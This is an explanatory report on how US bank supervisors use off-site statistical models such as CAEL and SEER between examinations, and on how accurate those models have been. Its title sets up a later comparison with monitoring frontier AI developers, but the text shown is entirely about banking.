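# Off-site early warning models in bank supervision: how they work, how accurate they have been, and whether AI developers could be monitored the same way

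## Bank examinations, ratings and the gap between them

An off-site early warning model is a statistical model that bank supervisors run on a bank's financial reports to estimate whether a bank that looks sound now will still look sound when examiners next visit. In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks alongside the states: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. All three examine banks on site on a schedule set by law and use statistical models to monitor them between visits.

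Bank supervision relies mainly on on-site examinations. Supervisors also use models because a rating describes a bank as the examiners found it, and a bank can change a lot in a year. Anyone who wants to monitor frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) the same way needs to know what examinations and models each contribute, so this section starts with the examinations.

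### What examiners do on site

Examiners inside a bank can see things that never appear in its published accounts. They review how the bank decides whom to lend to (its underwriting), its internal controls, and the loans themselves, and they classify the weaker loans as problems. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) notes that nobody has data on those classifications until the examination is over. Examiners also check whether the accounts are accurate. They uncovered the fraud at BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, which had both badly misstated their condition.

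At the end of the visit the examiners grade six components from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the initials spell CAMELS:

- capital adequacy: whether the owners' money in the bank is enough to absorb losses
- asset quality: mostly, whether borrowers will repay
- management: the competence of the board and executives, and their control of risk
- earnings
- liquidity: whether the bank can meet withdrawals and loan commitments at a reasonable cost
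- sensitivity to market risk: above all, what a change in interest rates would do to the bank

These grades depend on judgment as well as numbers. Capital worth 9 percent of assets may be ample for one bank and thin for another with riskier loans, so even the capital grade depends on the examiner's opinion of the loan book.

The examiners then give the bank as a whole a composite rating, also from 1 to 5, which is not an average of the component ratings. The current rules tell examiners to give "special consideration" to management. When the agencies analysed their own ratings from 2000 to 2025, they found that management had been the most influential component, particularly in recent years (Federal Register, 2026). This is a problem for anyone building a model, because the component with the most influence on the composite is also the one least directly connected to any financial ratio.

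### The line between 2 and 3

Supervisors treat banks with a composite of 1 or 2 as sound and banks with a 3, 4 or 5 as unsatisfactory. Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan (2002), in *Could a CAMELS Downgrade Model Improve Off-Site Surveillance?*, counted how many banks with each rating went on to fail. Their figures for 1993, which use the rating from at least a year before, look like this:

| Composite rating | Official meaning, in short | Banks | Failed in 1993 |
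|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | 2,396 | 1 (0.04%) |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound | 6,549 | 2 (0.03%) |
| 3 | Some supervisory concern | 1,877 | 4 (0.21%) |
| 4 | Unsafe and unsound, with serious deficiencies | 762 | 14 (1.84%) |
| 5 | Extremely unsafe and unsound, failure highly probable | 218 | 15 (6.88%) |

Even among banks rated 5, most survived the year. But the ratings separate weak banks from sound ones well. Of the 58 banks that failed from 1993 to 1998, 53 had been rated 3, 4 or 5 at least a year earlier.

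According to Collier and colleagues, a bank whose rating falls from 2 to 3 gets more frequent examinations and closer supervision, pays higher deposit insurance premiums, and may face legal restrictions on what it can do. Supervisors often follow up with an enforcement action that commits the bank to fixing a named problem. The Federal Register notice cites research by Kupiec and colleagues (2017) that found substantially lower loan growth at downgraded banks.

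This is also why the models concentrate on downgrades from a 1 or 2. Supervisors already watch a bank rated 3 intensively, so a forecast that it will slip to 4 gives them little to act on. They want to find banks that are getting worse despite a good rating, and such banks do exist. Gilbert and colleagues quote a finding by Curry (1997) that 74 percent of the banks that failed from 1980 through 1994 had an unsatisfactory rating two years before failure, which means that about a quarter did not.

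The meaning of the line may soon change. In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which the agencies agree on common standards, proposed to drop the special consideration for management. It also proposed that weak risk management should generally lead to a management rating of 3 or worse only if it creates material financial risk, with exceptions such as unreliable reporting and serious breaches of law. Comments closed on August 17. Debevoise's *What the FFIEC’s Proposed Revisions to CAMELS Exam Ratings Mean* (2026) notes that each agency would still have to put a final version into effect. In October, Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) described the Federal Reserve's work on ratings as ongoing. The definition of "unsafe or unsound", on which ratings 4 and 5 depend, is also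 changing. Under a joint FDIC and OCC rule effective November 2, 2026, a practice meets the definition only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, is likely to do so, or threatens a material loss to the insurance fund, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Finalize Standards For Unsafe Or Unsound Practices And MRAs* (2026).

If the proposal goes through, ratings will probably sit closer to the financial ratios, and models that predict ratings from ratios may look more accurate, but they would not be better at predicting failures. The council concedes that the change could reduce the information in the ratings, though it considers this unlikely. It cites Correia and colleagues (2025), whose research suggests that ratings in their current form have contained more information about bank failure than balance sheet figures alone.

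### How long the gap lasts

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency of examination* (2023) requires the Federal Reserve to conduct a full on-site examination of each bank it supervises at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The 2023 text defined smaller banks as those with total assets under $3 billion. Congress has since raised the limit to $6 billion, and the agencies wrote it into their rules in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026) lists the other conditions for banks under the Federal Reserve: ample capital, management and composite ratings of 1 or 2, no outstanding formal enforcement order, and limits on recent changes of control. The Federal Reserve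 can still examine any of these banks sooner if it sees a reason to.

The OCC has also loosened its own practice, leaving more to the examiner's discretion. American Banker's *Regulators reduce leverage ratio for community banks* reports that, since January 1, 2026, the OCC has dropped the community bank examination requirements set by its own policy rather than by law.

So more banks now qualify for the longer gap between examinations, which is reserved for banks with good ratings. *Early warning models for bank supervision*, by Jagtiani, Kolari and colleagues, summarises a 1998 study by Cole and Gunther that compared ratings with a statistical model as predictors of failure. The ratings did at least as well as the model when the examination was no more than one or two quarters old, but the model did better after that. A bank examined every 18 months has a rating older than two quarters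 for most of the cycle.

### The Call Report

Between examinations, supervisors have the Call Report, the standard financial report that every insured bank files each quarter. It contains a balance sheet and an income statement, and shows the bank's equity, loans 30 to 89 days late, loans at least 90 days late, write-offs, property seized from borrowers, earnings, and funding that could be withdrawn quickly. Modellers usually divide these amounts by total assets to compare banks of different sizes.

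According to Collier and colleagues, the figures become final 60 days after a quarter ends. Data for the quarter ending on March 31 become final around May 30 and remain the newest final figures until around August 29, by which time they are five months old.

The models also depend on the accuracy of the bank's bookkeeping. A loan to a risky borrower looks the same in the data as a loan to a sound one until the borrower misses a payment, so a bank can loosen its underwriting long before any ratio changes. Banks almost always revise the last Call Report they filed before an examination, which suggests that examinations improve the data the models use.

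### What happens when a model flags a bank

Off-site surveillance is the routine review of these reports for signs of trouble. The Federal Reserve's *Surveillance* page describes automated systems that combine Call Reports with examination data to identify banks whose condition is deteriorating, so that examiners can focus on them. Some of the tools are screens, for which experienced staff use their judgment to set thresholds on one or a few ratios. Others are statistical models, including the Federal Reserve's SEER and the FDIC's SCOR.

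At the FDIC, each bank has a case manager in a regional office. When the model flags a bank, the case manager has to review what the office knows about it and decide whether anything more needs to be done. Often nothing does, but if the review raises enough concern, the FDIC can schedule an examination or assign more staff to the bank. Surveillance also affects examinations that were already planned. Gilbert and colleagues explain that if the reports show a bank is heavily exposed to interest rates, supervisors add a specialist in that risk to the team.

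The model never sets the rating. A bank rated 2 keeps that rating, however bad its model score, until examiners decide to change it, so the most harm a wrong flag can do directly is to waste some people's time.

### Two ways to be wrong

A model that flags banks can miss a bank that goes on to a downgrade, or it can flag a bank that turns out to be fine. Take an invented group of 1,000 banks, all with ratings of 1 or 2, and suppose the model flags 80 of them:

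| | Downgraded at next examination | Still rated 1 or 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 20 of the 50 banks that examiners later downgraded, so its *share caught* is 40 percent. The other 30 banks are *missed downgrades*. Of the model's 80 flags, 20 were correct, so its *share of flags correct* is 25 percent. The other 60 flags are *false alarms*. The rest of this report uses these terms.

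Neither number means much without the other, because a supervisor could catch every downgrade by flagging all 1,000 banks or avoid every false alarm by flagging none. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The model above classified 910 of the 1,000 banks correctly, but flagging none would have been correct for 950.

The two errors also have different consequences. A missed downgrade means that supervisors react late, and in a bad case the bank fails when earlier action might have saved it. A false alarm takes up a few hours of a case manager's time. One false alarm does little harm, but Collier and colleagues worry that case managers who keep reviewing healthy banks will lose any reason to review conscientiously.

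Published papers rarely use the plain terms, and they use the technical ones inconsistently, so a reader who relies on the labels alone will get some results backwards. Collier and colleagues call a missed downgrade a "Type I error" and a "false negative". Jagtiani and colleagues also call a missed bad bank a Type-1 error, but they label it a "false positive", which is the reverse of the usual meaning.

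The denominators cause more trouble than the names. Collier and colleagues divide false alarms by all the banks the model flagged, while Jagtiani and colleagues divide them by all the banks that stayed sound. In the invented table, the first method gives 75 percent (60 of 80) and the second gives 6 percent (60 of 950). In a real example, Jagtiani and colleagues tested a simple model that predicted which of 499 banks would run short of capital. It caught 30 of the 38 that did and wrongly flagged 92 of the 461 that did not, which they report as an error of about 20 percent. But 92 of the model's 122 flags were wrong, or 75 percent, so a case manager working through them would have found about three healthy banks for every weak one.

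These tests all count a downgrade as caught if the model flagged the bank before the examination, whether or not staff already knew it was in trouble. Collier and colleagues say that regional offices often did know, so the tests overstate what the model added.

### Base rates, fair tests and the arithmetic of a model

The *base rate* is the percentage of examined banks that get a downgrade, and it is also the percentage of flags that would be correct, on average, if banks were flagged at random. In the invented table it is 5 percent, so a model that is right 25 percent of the time does five times better than chance. By Collier and colleagues' counts for 1986 to 2002, examiners downgraded 7,162 of 126,505 banks examined, or 5.7 percent. But the rate varied widely. It was 16 percent on the reports of 1986 and under 2 percent on those of 1995, so being right about one flag in four would be a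 poor result for 1986 but a good one for 1995. The rate also depends on a bank's current rating. Gilbert and colleagues found that in 1990 about 12 percent of 2-rated banks fell to unsatisfactory, compared with less than 2 percent of 1-rated banks.

An *out-of-sample test* checks a model on data from a later period than the data used to build it. Without such a test, a model may rely on numbers that matched past downgrades only by chance. Collier and colleagues give the example of a bank with unusually many left-handed tellers, which might well correlate with poor ratings one year but would not help predict them the next. Jagtiani and colleagues guarded against this by fitting their models to banks that ran short of capital in 1989 and then testing the models on 1990. A test can still overstate a model's accuracy if it uses Call Report figures that the bank corrected only after the examiners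 came. Collier and colleagues reduce that problem by testing mainly on examinations four to six months after the report.

Most of the models are a *logit* or a *probit*, and both are simpler than they sound. The model multiplies each of a bank's ratios by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score. It then turns the score into a probability. A toy version with two ratios might be:

score = −2 + 0.9 × (late loans as % of assets) − 0.15 × (equity as % of assets)

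probability of downgrade = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A bank with late loans of 1 percent and equity of 10 percent scores −2.6, which gives a probability of about 7 percent. A bank with late loans of 3 percent and equity of 8 percent scores −0.5, or about 38 percent. Because the second formula traces an S-shaped curve, the same rise in late loans increases the probability more in the middle of the range. One extra point of late loans takes the first bank from 7 to 15 percent and the second from 38 to 60. This kind of model is called a logit. A probit uses the bell curve of the normal distribution for the last step and usually ranks banks in nearly the same order.

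To set the weights, the modeller takes past banks, marks each one 1 if it was downgraded within some period and 0 if it came through an examination without a downgrade, and has a computer find the weights that make those outcomes most probable. Other versions work the same way but give a separate probability for each of the five ratings. Supervisors themselves have to choose the cut-off, the probability at which a bank goes on the list for review. Their choice depends a good deal on how many reviews their staff can complete in a quarter.

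## Ratio screens and the first failure models, 1970s to early 1990s

Before 1975, off-site surveillance of American banks mostly consisted of examiners reading a bank's Call Report and looking for changes since the previous one. Computer time cost too much for anything more systematic. *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in the FDIC's history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, gives the price of an IBM mainframe, in 1992 dollars, as about $25 for each instruction per second in 1964, about $9 in 1971 and 64 cents in 1979.

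United States National Bank failed in 1973 and Franklin National Bank in 1974, while computers were getting cheaper. The OCC supervised both of these large national banks and had not foreseen either failure. In 1974 the head of the OCC, Comptroller James Smith, hired the accounting firm Haskins & Sells to review how the agency worked. The FDIC describes the review as a response to the 1973 failure, but the OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* attributes it to rapid change in the banking industry and mentions neither bank.

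Haskins & Sells reported in 1975 that the OCC's examination policy was inefficient. It advised the agency to concentrate on weak banks, spend less time auditing assets in detail and more on judging management and internal controls, collect more data from banks, and analyse the data by computer. The study led to both the first computerised system and the first big cut in examinations. The OCC began to follow the advice in 1976, when it extended the gap between examinations to 18 months for banks with assets under $300 million. The number of examinations of national banks fell from 5,426 that year to 2,886 in 1977.

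### Comparing a bank with its peers

The OCC started the National Bank Surveillance System in 1975. It condensed each national bank's Call Report into a Bank Performance Report, which showed the bank's main ratios next to those of a group of similar banks. Another part, the Anomaly Severity Ranking System, ranked the banks in each group on selected ratios so that staff could pick out banks with extreme values.

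Suppose a bank has lent out 75 percent of its assets. To judge whether that is unusual, an analyst needs to know what is normal for similar banks. If 96 out of 100 similar banks have lent out a smaller share, the bank is at the 96th percentile of its peer group, and the analyst has a reason to ask why. By the 1990s the agencies used 25 peer groups, defined by a bank's size, its number of branches and whether it was in a metropolitan area. The successor to the OCC's report, described in the FDIC's *UBPR Handout*, still shows a bank's ratios beside peer averages and percentile ranks. The FFIEC, the interagency council behind the proposed changes to CAMELS, publishes it today.

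A rank only compares a bank with other banks. If all the banks in a peer group make the same bad loans, their ranks don't change. A ratio can also reflect something other than risk. FDIC researchers found that heavy reliance on deposits over $100,000 was the best predictor of failure for banks they followed from 1984 and 1986. They then noticed that 84 percent of Texas banks were in the top two fifths on that ratio. Texas did not let banks open branches, which may have forced them to rely on large deposits. The researchers concluded that the ratio mainly identified Texas banks, and dropped it.

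The other agencies soon built their own systems. *Are the Causes of Bank Distress Changing?* (King, Nuxoll and Yeager, 2005) describes the FDIC's 1977 system, which included "Just A Warning System", a set of screens on 12 ratios. The Federal Reserve's system measured how unusual each of seven ratios was, in standard deviations, and added up the results.

Fixed thresholds flagged too many banks to be much help in deciding where to send examiners. In the first quarter of 1984, the FDIC's screens gave top-priority flags to more than a third of banks (2,758 of about 7,400), including 100 of the 168 with assets of $1 billion or more. The FDIC thinks the thresholds probably ignored differences between how large and small banks operate.

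### The first failure models

Meanwhile, economists were trying to find out which ratios predicted failure. They borrowed their main method, *discriminant analysis*, from Edward Altman, who in 1968 had used it with five variables to identify manufacturing firms headed for bankruptcy. The method starts with two groups whose outcomes are known, such as failed banks and surviving banks. Like a logit, it gives each ratio a weight and adds up the results, but it chooses the weights that push the two groups' average scores as far apart as possible, relative to the spread of scores within each group. The researcher then picks a cut-off between the two averages and uses it to classify new banks.

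According to King and colleagues, the method made it hard to test how much each ratio mattered, and it worked badly when one group was much larger than the other. Failed banks are rare, so researchers usually compared them with a small sample of safe banks, chosen at random or matched on characteristics unrelated to risk.

Small samples like these can make a model look much better than it is. If a model classifies 90 percent of failing banks and 90 percent of survivors correctly, then 90 percent of its flags are correct in a sample with equal numbers of each. Among 1,000 banks of which 10 will fail, the same model flags 9 of the 10 but also 99 of the 990 survivors, so only about 8 percent of its flags are correct.

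Logit models removed the need for a matched sample, and Daniel Martin's 1977 study showed what they could do. He used every bank that the Federal Reserve supervised, while most others worked with a few hundred observations at most. King and colleagues list his study alongside those of Meyer and Pifer, Stuhr and van Wicklen, and Hanweck:

| Study | What it predicted | Method | Observations | Period |
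|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Pifer, 1970 | Failure | Ordinary regression | 60 | 1948–65 |
| Stuhr and van Wicklen, 1974 | Supervisors' rating | Discriminant analysis | 214 | 1967–68 |
| Martin, 1977 | Failure | Logit | 33,627 | 1969–76 |
| Hanweck, 1977 | Failure | Probit | 221 | 1971–76 |

Martin tried 25 ratios in several combinations to find the best fit. Capital, liquidity and profitability were the strongest predictors. He had no direct measure of asset quality, but two indirect ones, the money set aside for loan losses and the concentration of the loan book, also mattered. A search through 25 ratios can turn up chance patterns, but other researchers repeatedly found similar results with different banks and methods. Profitability, capital, asset quality and liquidity were significant in almost every study of the 1970s and 1980s, although researchers measured them in different ways.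 Low capital and poor asset quality were the most consistent predictors.

Some of the early models also used the examiners' own classifications of problem loans. These improved predictions, but a model that needs an examiner's findings can hardly replace an examination. In 1982 the agencies added data on late loans and loans no longer accruing interest to the Call Report, and after that the examiners' classifications improved predictions very little.

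King and colleagues say that the consistency of these findings motivated the common rating system that the agencies adopted in November 1979. Capital, asset quality, earnings and liquidity became four of its five components, with management as the fifth. The system was called CAMEL until 1997, when the agencies added sensitivity to market risk. Ratios predict ratings as well as they do partly because examiners were grading banks on the same four qualities that the modellers had found in the ratios.

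### CAEL, an examiner's judgment in a formula

The FDIC replaced its screens with CAEL, which it first ran on the Call Reports for December 1985. The name is CAMEL without the M, because the FDIC did not try to model management. CAEL was an *expert system*, a program that imitates the steps a specialist would take. The FDIC designed it to produce the rating examiners would have given had they visited the bank on the date of the report.

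The FDIC describes a system of 19 ratios, while King and colleagues count four for each of the four components, or 16. Either way, people chose the weights, and no statistical procedure estimated them from past downgrades. The calculation went like this:

1. CAEL compared the bank's ratios with those of its peer group. There were three groups of commercial banks, divided by size, and one of savings institutions.
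2. It combined the ratios for each component into a component rating, using weights that analysts set by judgment.
3. It multiplied the four component ratings by their own weights and added them up to get a composite between 0.50 and 5.49, which rounds to a rating from 1 to 5.
4. It compared the composite with the bank's last rating from examiners. If CAEL's was much worse, the bank went on a review list.

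Suppose a bank was rated 2 at its last examination and has CAEL ratings of 2.1 for capital, 3.4 for asset quality, 3.0 for earnings and 2.2 for liquidity. With invented weights of 25, 40, 20 and 15 percent, its composite is 2.8, which is close to a 3.

Each quarter, the FDIC also adjusted the tables behind the component ratings so that the distribution of CAEL ratings roughly matched that of examiners' ratings over the previous year. This kept the scores realistic in normal times. But if most banks got worse together, the distribution of CAEL ratings would not show it until examiners had started giving worse ratings themselves.

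Regional staff had to review every bank on the list. They had to follow up with the bank if they agreed with the CAEL result, or send their reasons to Washington in writing if they disagreed. The list contained only 1 to 3 percent of the banks that CAEL covered, a much smaller share than the 1984 screens had flagged.

The FDIC checked CAEL's predictions for 1987 to 1994. Of the banks CAEL flagged, 52 percent were downgraded within six months, about three times the base rate of 16 percent. But CAEL predicted only 715 of the 2,867 downgrades, or 25 percent. The FDIC chose to accept these misses to avoid sending examiners to sound banks.

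Even the 25 percent overstates CAEL's accuracy, because in those years CAEL did not cover banks rated 1 or banks with assets over $1 billion. Including downgrades of 1-rated banks raises the total to 3,810. The FDIC puts the share caught at 14.3 percent on this basis, although 715 out of 3,810 is nearly 19 percent. The FDIC also seems to have counted all downgrades, not only those to 3 or worse, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for later models. The test was also not entirely independent of CAEL, since a flag could lead the FDIC to examine a bank sooner and so find the problem within the six months.

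CAEL remained the FDIC's main off-site tool until a statistical model, SCOR, replaced it in 1998. The Federal Reserve had started using its own statistical model, later called SEER, five years earlier.

### Why the warnings came late

CAEL was designed to estimate a bank's present condition, but a bank that will eventually fail can look healthy for years. FDIC researchers compared banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982, the banks that later failed had equity of 8.29 percent of assets, only slightly less than the survivors' 8.84 percent, and both groups were profitable. By 1984, the banks that later failed were losing money and their equity had fallen to 6.85 percent, while the survivors still had 8.64 percent.

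In 1982, the banks that would later fail were taking more risk than those that would survive. Loans made up 59.8 percent of their assets, compared with 49.6 percent at the survivors. They also earned more interest and fees on their loans, which suggests that they were lending to riskier borrowers. Supervisors told the FDIC in interviews that a bank heading for a crisis typically grows quickly for up to two years and reports excellent earnings, because its new loans have not had time to go bad. They said loan quality then slips for another year or two before the crisis comes.

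In the mid-1980s the FDIC built a second system to catch that first stage. It ranked banks on their growth, their loans and long-term securities, their volatile funding and their equity, and flagged the top 5 percent of the fast growers. The researchers compared the scores for December 1984 with the failures that followed. The tenth of banks with the highest scores accounted for only 8 percent of failures in the first year and 4 percent in the second, but for more than 20 percent in each of the next three. In the first year, 39 percent of failures came from the tenth with the lowest scores, probably because banks in serious trouble were already shrinking.

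A model that measures risk-taking can give early warnings, but it also gives many false alarms. The FDIC researchers also looked for characteristics that predicted failure four or five years ahead. Among the banks of 1988, two high-risk groups, defined by their loans and return on assets, contained 107 of the 133 that later failed. But these groups contained 3,793 banks, 35 percent of those in the study, and about 97 percent of the banks in the groups survived. The researchers chose these characteristics knowing which banks had failed, so a real forecast would probably have done worse. Among banks with heavy lending, the best second predictor also kept changing, from interest and fees to asset growth, then return on assets, then average salaries.

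### Fewer examiners, longer gaps

The agencies had none of this evidence in the early 1980s, when they were deciding how much they could rely on their new systems. The OCC had a computer-shaped cake at its 120th anniversary party in 1983. Officials used their new ability to analyse Call Reports to help justify fewer examinations, and therefore fewer examiners.

The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, another chapter of the same history, reports that the cuts reduced the number of field examiners by 19 percent at the FDIC and 20 percent at the OCC from 1979 to 1984. Examinations by federal agencies, and by the states whose work they accepted, fell from about 12,300 in 1981 to about 8,300 in 1985. By 1985 the FDIC's schedule allowed a small bank with a good rating to go five years without an examination. From 1980 to 1985, the number of banks with a rating of 4 or 5 rose from 217 to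 1,140.

| Rating | Average days between examinations, 1979 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 845 |
| 2 | 396 | 656 |
| 3 | 338 | 407 |
| 4 | 285 | 363 |
| 5 | 257 | 313 |

The agencies had meant to move examiners from healthy banks to troubled ones, but the gaps between examinations grew for troubled banks too. Computers were part of the reason, but the Carter and Reagan administrations also wanted a smaller government. In 1981 the OCC froze hiring on Reagan's orders, and the FDIC did the same, although as an independent agency it did not have to.

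### What the longer gaps did

Of the 1,617 banks that failed or needed assistance from 1980 to 1994, about 36 percent had a rating of 1 or 2 two years earlier. Among those whose rating was less than a year old at that point, the share was 26 percent. Gilbert and colleagues quote 74 percent with unsatisfactory ratings, which matches this narrower group; the figure for all 1,617 banks was about 64 percent. The FDIC concludes that out-of-date examinations were the most important reason supervisors missed these banks.

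The comparison is weaker than it looks because the agencies deliberately waited longer between examinations of well-rated banks, so old ratings were more likely to be good ones. Dropping the old ratings would therefore reduce the percentage of 1s and 2s even if new examinations would have found nothing wrong.

The change over time is better evidence. After setting aside old ratings, fraud and a few other special cases, the FDIC found that two years before failure, 28 percent of the banks that failed from 1980 to 1986 had a rating of 1 or 2, compared with 12 percent of those that failed from 1987 to 1994. Examinations became more frequent in the later period, but examiners had also seen several years of bank failures by then and may have become quicker to give bad ratings. The FDIC attributes only part of the improvement to the extra examinations.

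Comparing the agencies does not settle the question either. The Federal Reserve kept its examination staff almost intact, and it supervised very few of the failed banks that had good ratings. But it supervised only about 7 percent of banks, and hardly any in Texas, where failures were most concentrated.

The FDIC calls the cuts "a public policy failure". It says it is reasonable to assume that more examinations would have caught problems earlier and reduced losses, but that this is "impossible to demonstrate empirically". Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports on a later paper, which estimated that a lapse in supervision led to about 24 additional failures and cost the insurance fund about $5.4 billion. That estimate supports the FDIC's assumption about the direction of the effect, but a lapse in supervision is a more drastic change than a longer wait between examinations.

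The cuts probably made the surveillance systems less accurate as well. The agencies were using the models as a reason to cut back examinations, but research cited by the FDIC found that examinations push banks to admit loan losses promptly in their Call Reports, which supplied the models' data. The FDIC does not measure how much accuracy its own systems lost this way.

The FDIC began to reverse course in 1986, when it called for an examination at least every 24 months for banks rated 1 or 2 and every year for the rest. At the end of that year, 1,814 of the commercial banks it supervised had gone three years without an examination. By 1989 the number had fallen to 92. The OCC's *Evolution of Bank Supervision* says that by the end of the decade off-site monitoring clearly could not replace examinations, though it could usefully complement them. In 1991 Congress wrote the present examination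 cycle of 12 or 18 months into law.

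## The Federal Reserve's SEER models, 1994 to 2005

In the surveillance systems of the 1980s, people chose how much weight to give each financial ratio. The Federal Reserve's system, the Uniform Bank Surveillance Screen, used four ratios: capital, net income, liquid assets, and loans that were late or no longer accruing interest, each as a share of total assets. It ranked each bank's ratios against those of banks of similar size, then added the four percentile ranks with equal weight. The banks with the worst totals went on an "exception list" for closer analysis.

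Nobody had tested whether these ratios were the right ones or whether they deserved equal weight. A bank's score could also jump just because the bank had grown into the next size group and was being compared with new peers. In 1993 the Federal Reserve replaced the screen with the Financial Institutions Monitoring System, or FIMS, which used weights estimated statistically. *FIMS: A New Monitoring System for Banking Institutions* (1995), an article by Federal Reserve staff members Rebel Cole, Barbara Cornyn and Jeffery Gunther, describes the system. It later became known as SEER, the System for Estimating Examination Ratings. *Enhancements to the System's Off-Site Bank Surveillance Program* (2006), a letter from the Federal Reserve to its supervisory staff, dates SEER from 1994.

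### A rating for today and a risk of failure

SEER consisted of two models. The *rating model* estimated the composite rating that examiners would give a bank if they examined it now. The *risk rank model* estimated the probability that the bank would fail within two years. A bank counted as failed if its tangible capital fell below 2 percent of its assets, because the law generally required regulators to close such a bank within 90 days.

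The rating model estimated the probability that a bank would receive each of the five possible ratings, then averaged the ratings, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of a 1, a 60 percent chance of a 2, a 25 percent chance of a 3 and a 5 percent chance of a 4. Its estimated rating is 0.10 × 1 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.05 × 4, or 2.25. If examiners last gave the bank a 1, the higher estimate is a reason to look at it again.

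Federal Reserve staff started with about thirty candidate inputs from earlier research and examination reports. A computer then removed those that did not significantly improve the models' fit. Seven ratios mattered in both models in every period tested: loans 30 to 89 days late, loans at least 90 days late, loans no longer accruing interest, foreclosed property, tangible capital, net income and investment securities. The risk rank model also used loan loss reserves and large certificates of deposit.

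The rating model also used the bank's last composite rating and last management rating, which reflected some of what examiners had learned on site. It took two more inputs from the surveillance screen it replaced, the composite score and a ranking of how fast the bank had grown.

Staff also tried adding state unemployment, income and housing permits to the model. These had considerable explanatory power by themselves but did not significantly improve the forecasts when combined with a bank's own ratios, presumably because a weak local economy had already shown up in late loans.

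The Federal Reserve tested the rating model on 27,083 cases, using Call Reports from December 1989 to March 1992. For each quarter, staff estimated the model's weights on earlier data and then compared its ratings with those that examiners assigned from the same quarter's figures. The model's ratings matched the examiners' 74.6 percent of the time, compared with about 57 percent for the old screen when its scores were converted to ratings.

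That comparison makes the new model look better than it was, because the model used each bank's previous rating and the screen did not. More than two thirds of the banks got the same rating as at their previous examination, so simply repeating that rating would have been clearly more accurate than the screen and fairly close to the model. The model's gain over repeating the previous rating is the better measure of what the ratios added, and it was at most about eight percentage points.

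The model also did well at the line between ratings of 2 and 3. Examiners rated 7,344 banks in the test 3, 4 or 5, and another 262 failed. The model put 83 percent of these 7,606 banks at 3 or worse, compared with 67 percent for the screen. But as before, many of these banks already had bad ratings, so 83 percent is not the share of downgrades the model caught.

### Why one model stood still

When Gilbert, Meyer and Vaughan tested SEER in 2002, analysts were re-estimating its rating model every quarter, but its risk rank model still used weights estimated on data ending in 1991.

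Gilbert and colleagues give a reason for having one model with fixed weights and one that is re-estimated. If the weights never change, any change in a bank's estimated probability of failure must come from the bank's own figures, so analysts can compare estimates from 1993 and 1999 on the same basis. But the causes of trouble at banks can change, and a fixed model will not adjust to them. Re-estimating the rating model updates its weights to reflect what examiners have recently been finding.

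This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't seem to have been the original plan. In 1995 the Federal Reserve described both models as updated quarterly. For the risk rank model, that meant re-estimating the weights using Call Reports from two years earlier and the record of which banks had failed since. Any updating after the launch cannot have lasted, since the weights in use in 2002 were from 1991 data.

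Bank failures fell from 122 in 1992 to 41 in 1993 and 11 in 1994. According to *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (Cole and Gunther, 1995), a model of this kind typically needs 50 to 100 failures to produce accurate forecasts. The Federal Reserve kept its model's weights fixed partly because there were too few new failures to update them, an explanation Gilbert and colleagues also give, but the fixed weights turned out to have a use.

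There were still enough downgrades to build a model that predicted them. From 1993 to 1998, examiners lowered between 102 and 182 banks a year from a rating of 1 or 2 to a 3 or worse. Supervisors cared most about these downgrades, but neither SEER model predicted them directly.

### A model built for downgrades

Gilbert and colleagues built such a model to see whether it would beat SEER. Their probit model uses only banks rated 1 or 2 at the end of a year and estimates the probability that examiners will downgrade them to 3 or worse within the next two years. They left out banks less than five years old because new banks often lose money at first without being in trouble, and supervisors watch them closely anyway.

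The model has 13 inputs. Ten are ratios from the Call Report, and one is the bank's size. The other two come from the last examination: whether the bank's composite rating is a 2 rather than a 1, and whether its management rating is worse than its composite.

Here is the calculation for an invented bank with $100 million in assets and a rating of 2. Gilbert and colleagues estimated the weights from year-end 1989 reports and the downgrades of 1990 and 1991. Ratios are in percent of assets.

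| Input | Bank's value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −2.053 |
| Business loans | 10 | 0.010 | +0.100 |
| Home loans | 15 | −0.005 | −0.075 |
| Large certificates of deposit | 10 | 0.017 | +0.170 |
| Net worth | 9 | −0.053 | −0.477 |
| Loans at least 90 days late | 0.3 | 0.396 | +0.119 |
| Loans 30 to 89 days late | 1 | 0.100 | +0.100 |
| Loans not accruing interest | 0.5 | 0.227 | +0.114 |
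| Net income | 1 | −0.242 | −0.242 |
| Securities | 25 | −0.015 | −0.375 |
| Foreclosed property | 0.2 | 0.212 | +0.042 |
| Size (natural log of assets in thousands) | 11.513 | 0.076 | +0.875 |
| Rated 2, not 1 | 1 | 0.622 | +0.622 |
| Management rated worse than composite | 0 | 0.488 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **−1.080** |

The probability of a downgrade is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below −1.080, which is 14.0 percent. That was not alarming for the time, since about 12 percent of 2-rated banks fell to unsatisfactory ratings in 1990 alone.

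Now suppose that examiners had rated the bank's management 3 but still rated the bank as a whole 2, and that its Call Report was unchanged. The last input goes from 0 to 1, which raises the score by 0.488 to −0.592 and almost doubles the probability of a downgrade, to 27.7 percent.

A bank's finances have to get much worse to move the score that far. The bank would have to go from a profit of 1 percent of its assets to a loss of about 1 percent, or its loans at least 90 days late would have to rise from 0.3 percent of assets to about 1.5 percent. According to the formula, even losing all of its equity would not quite be enough.

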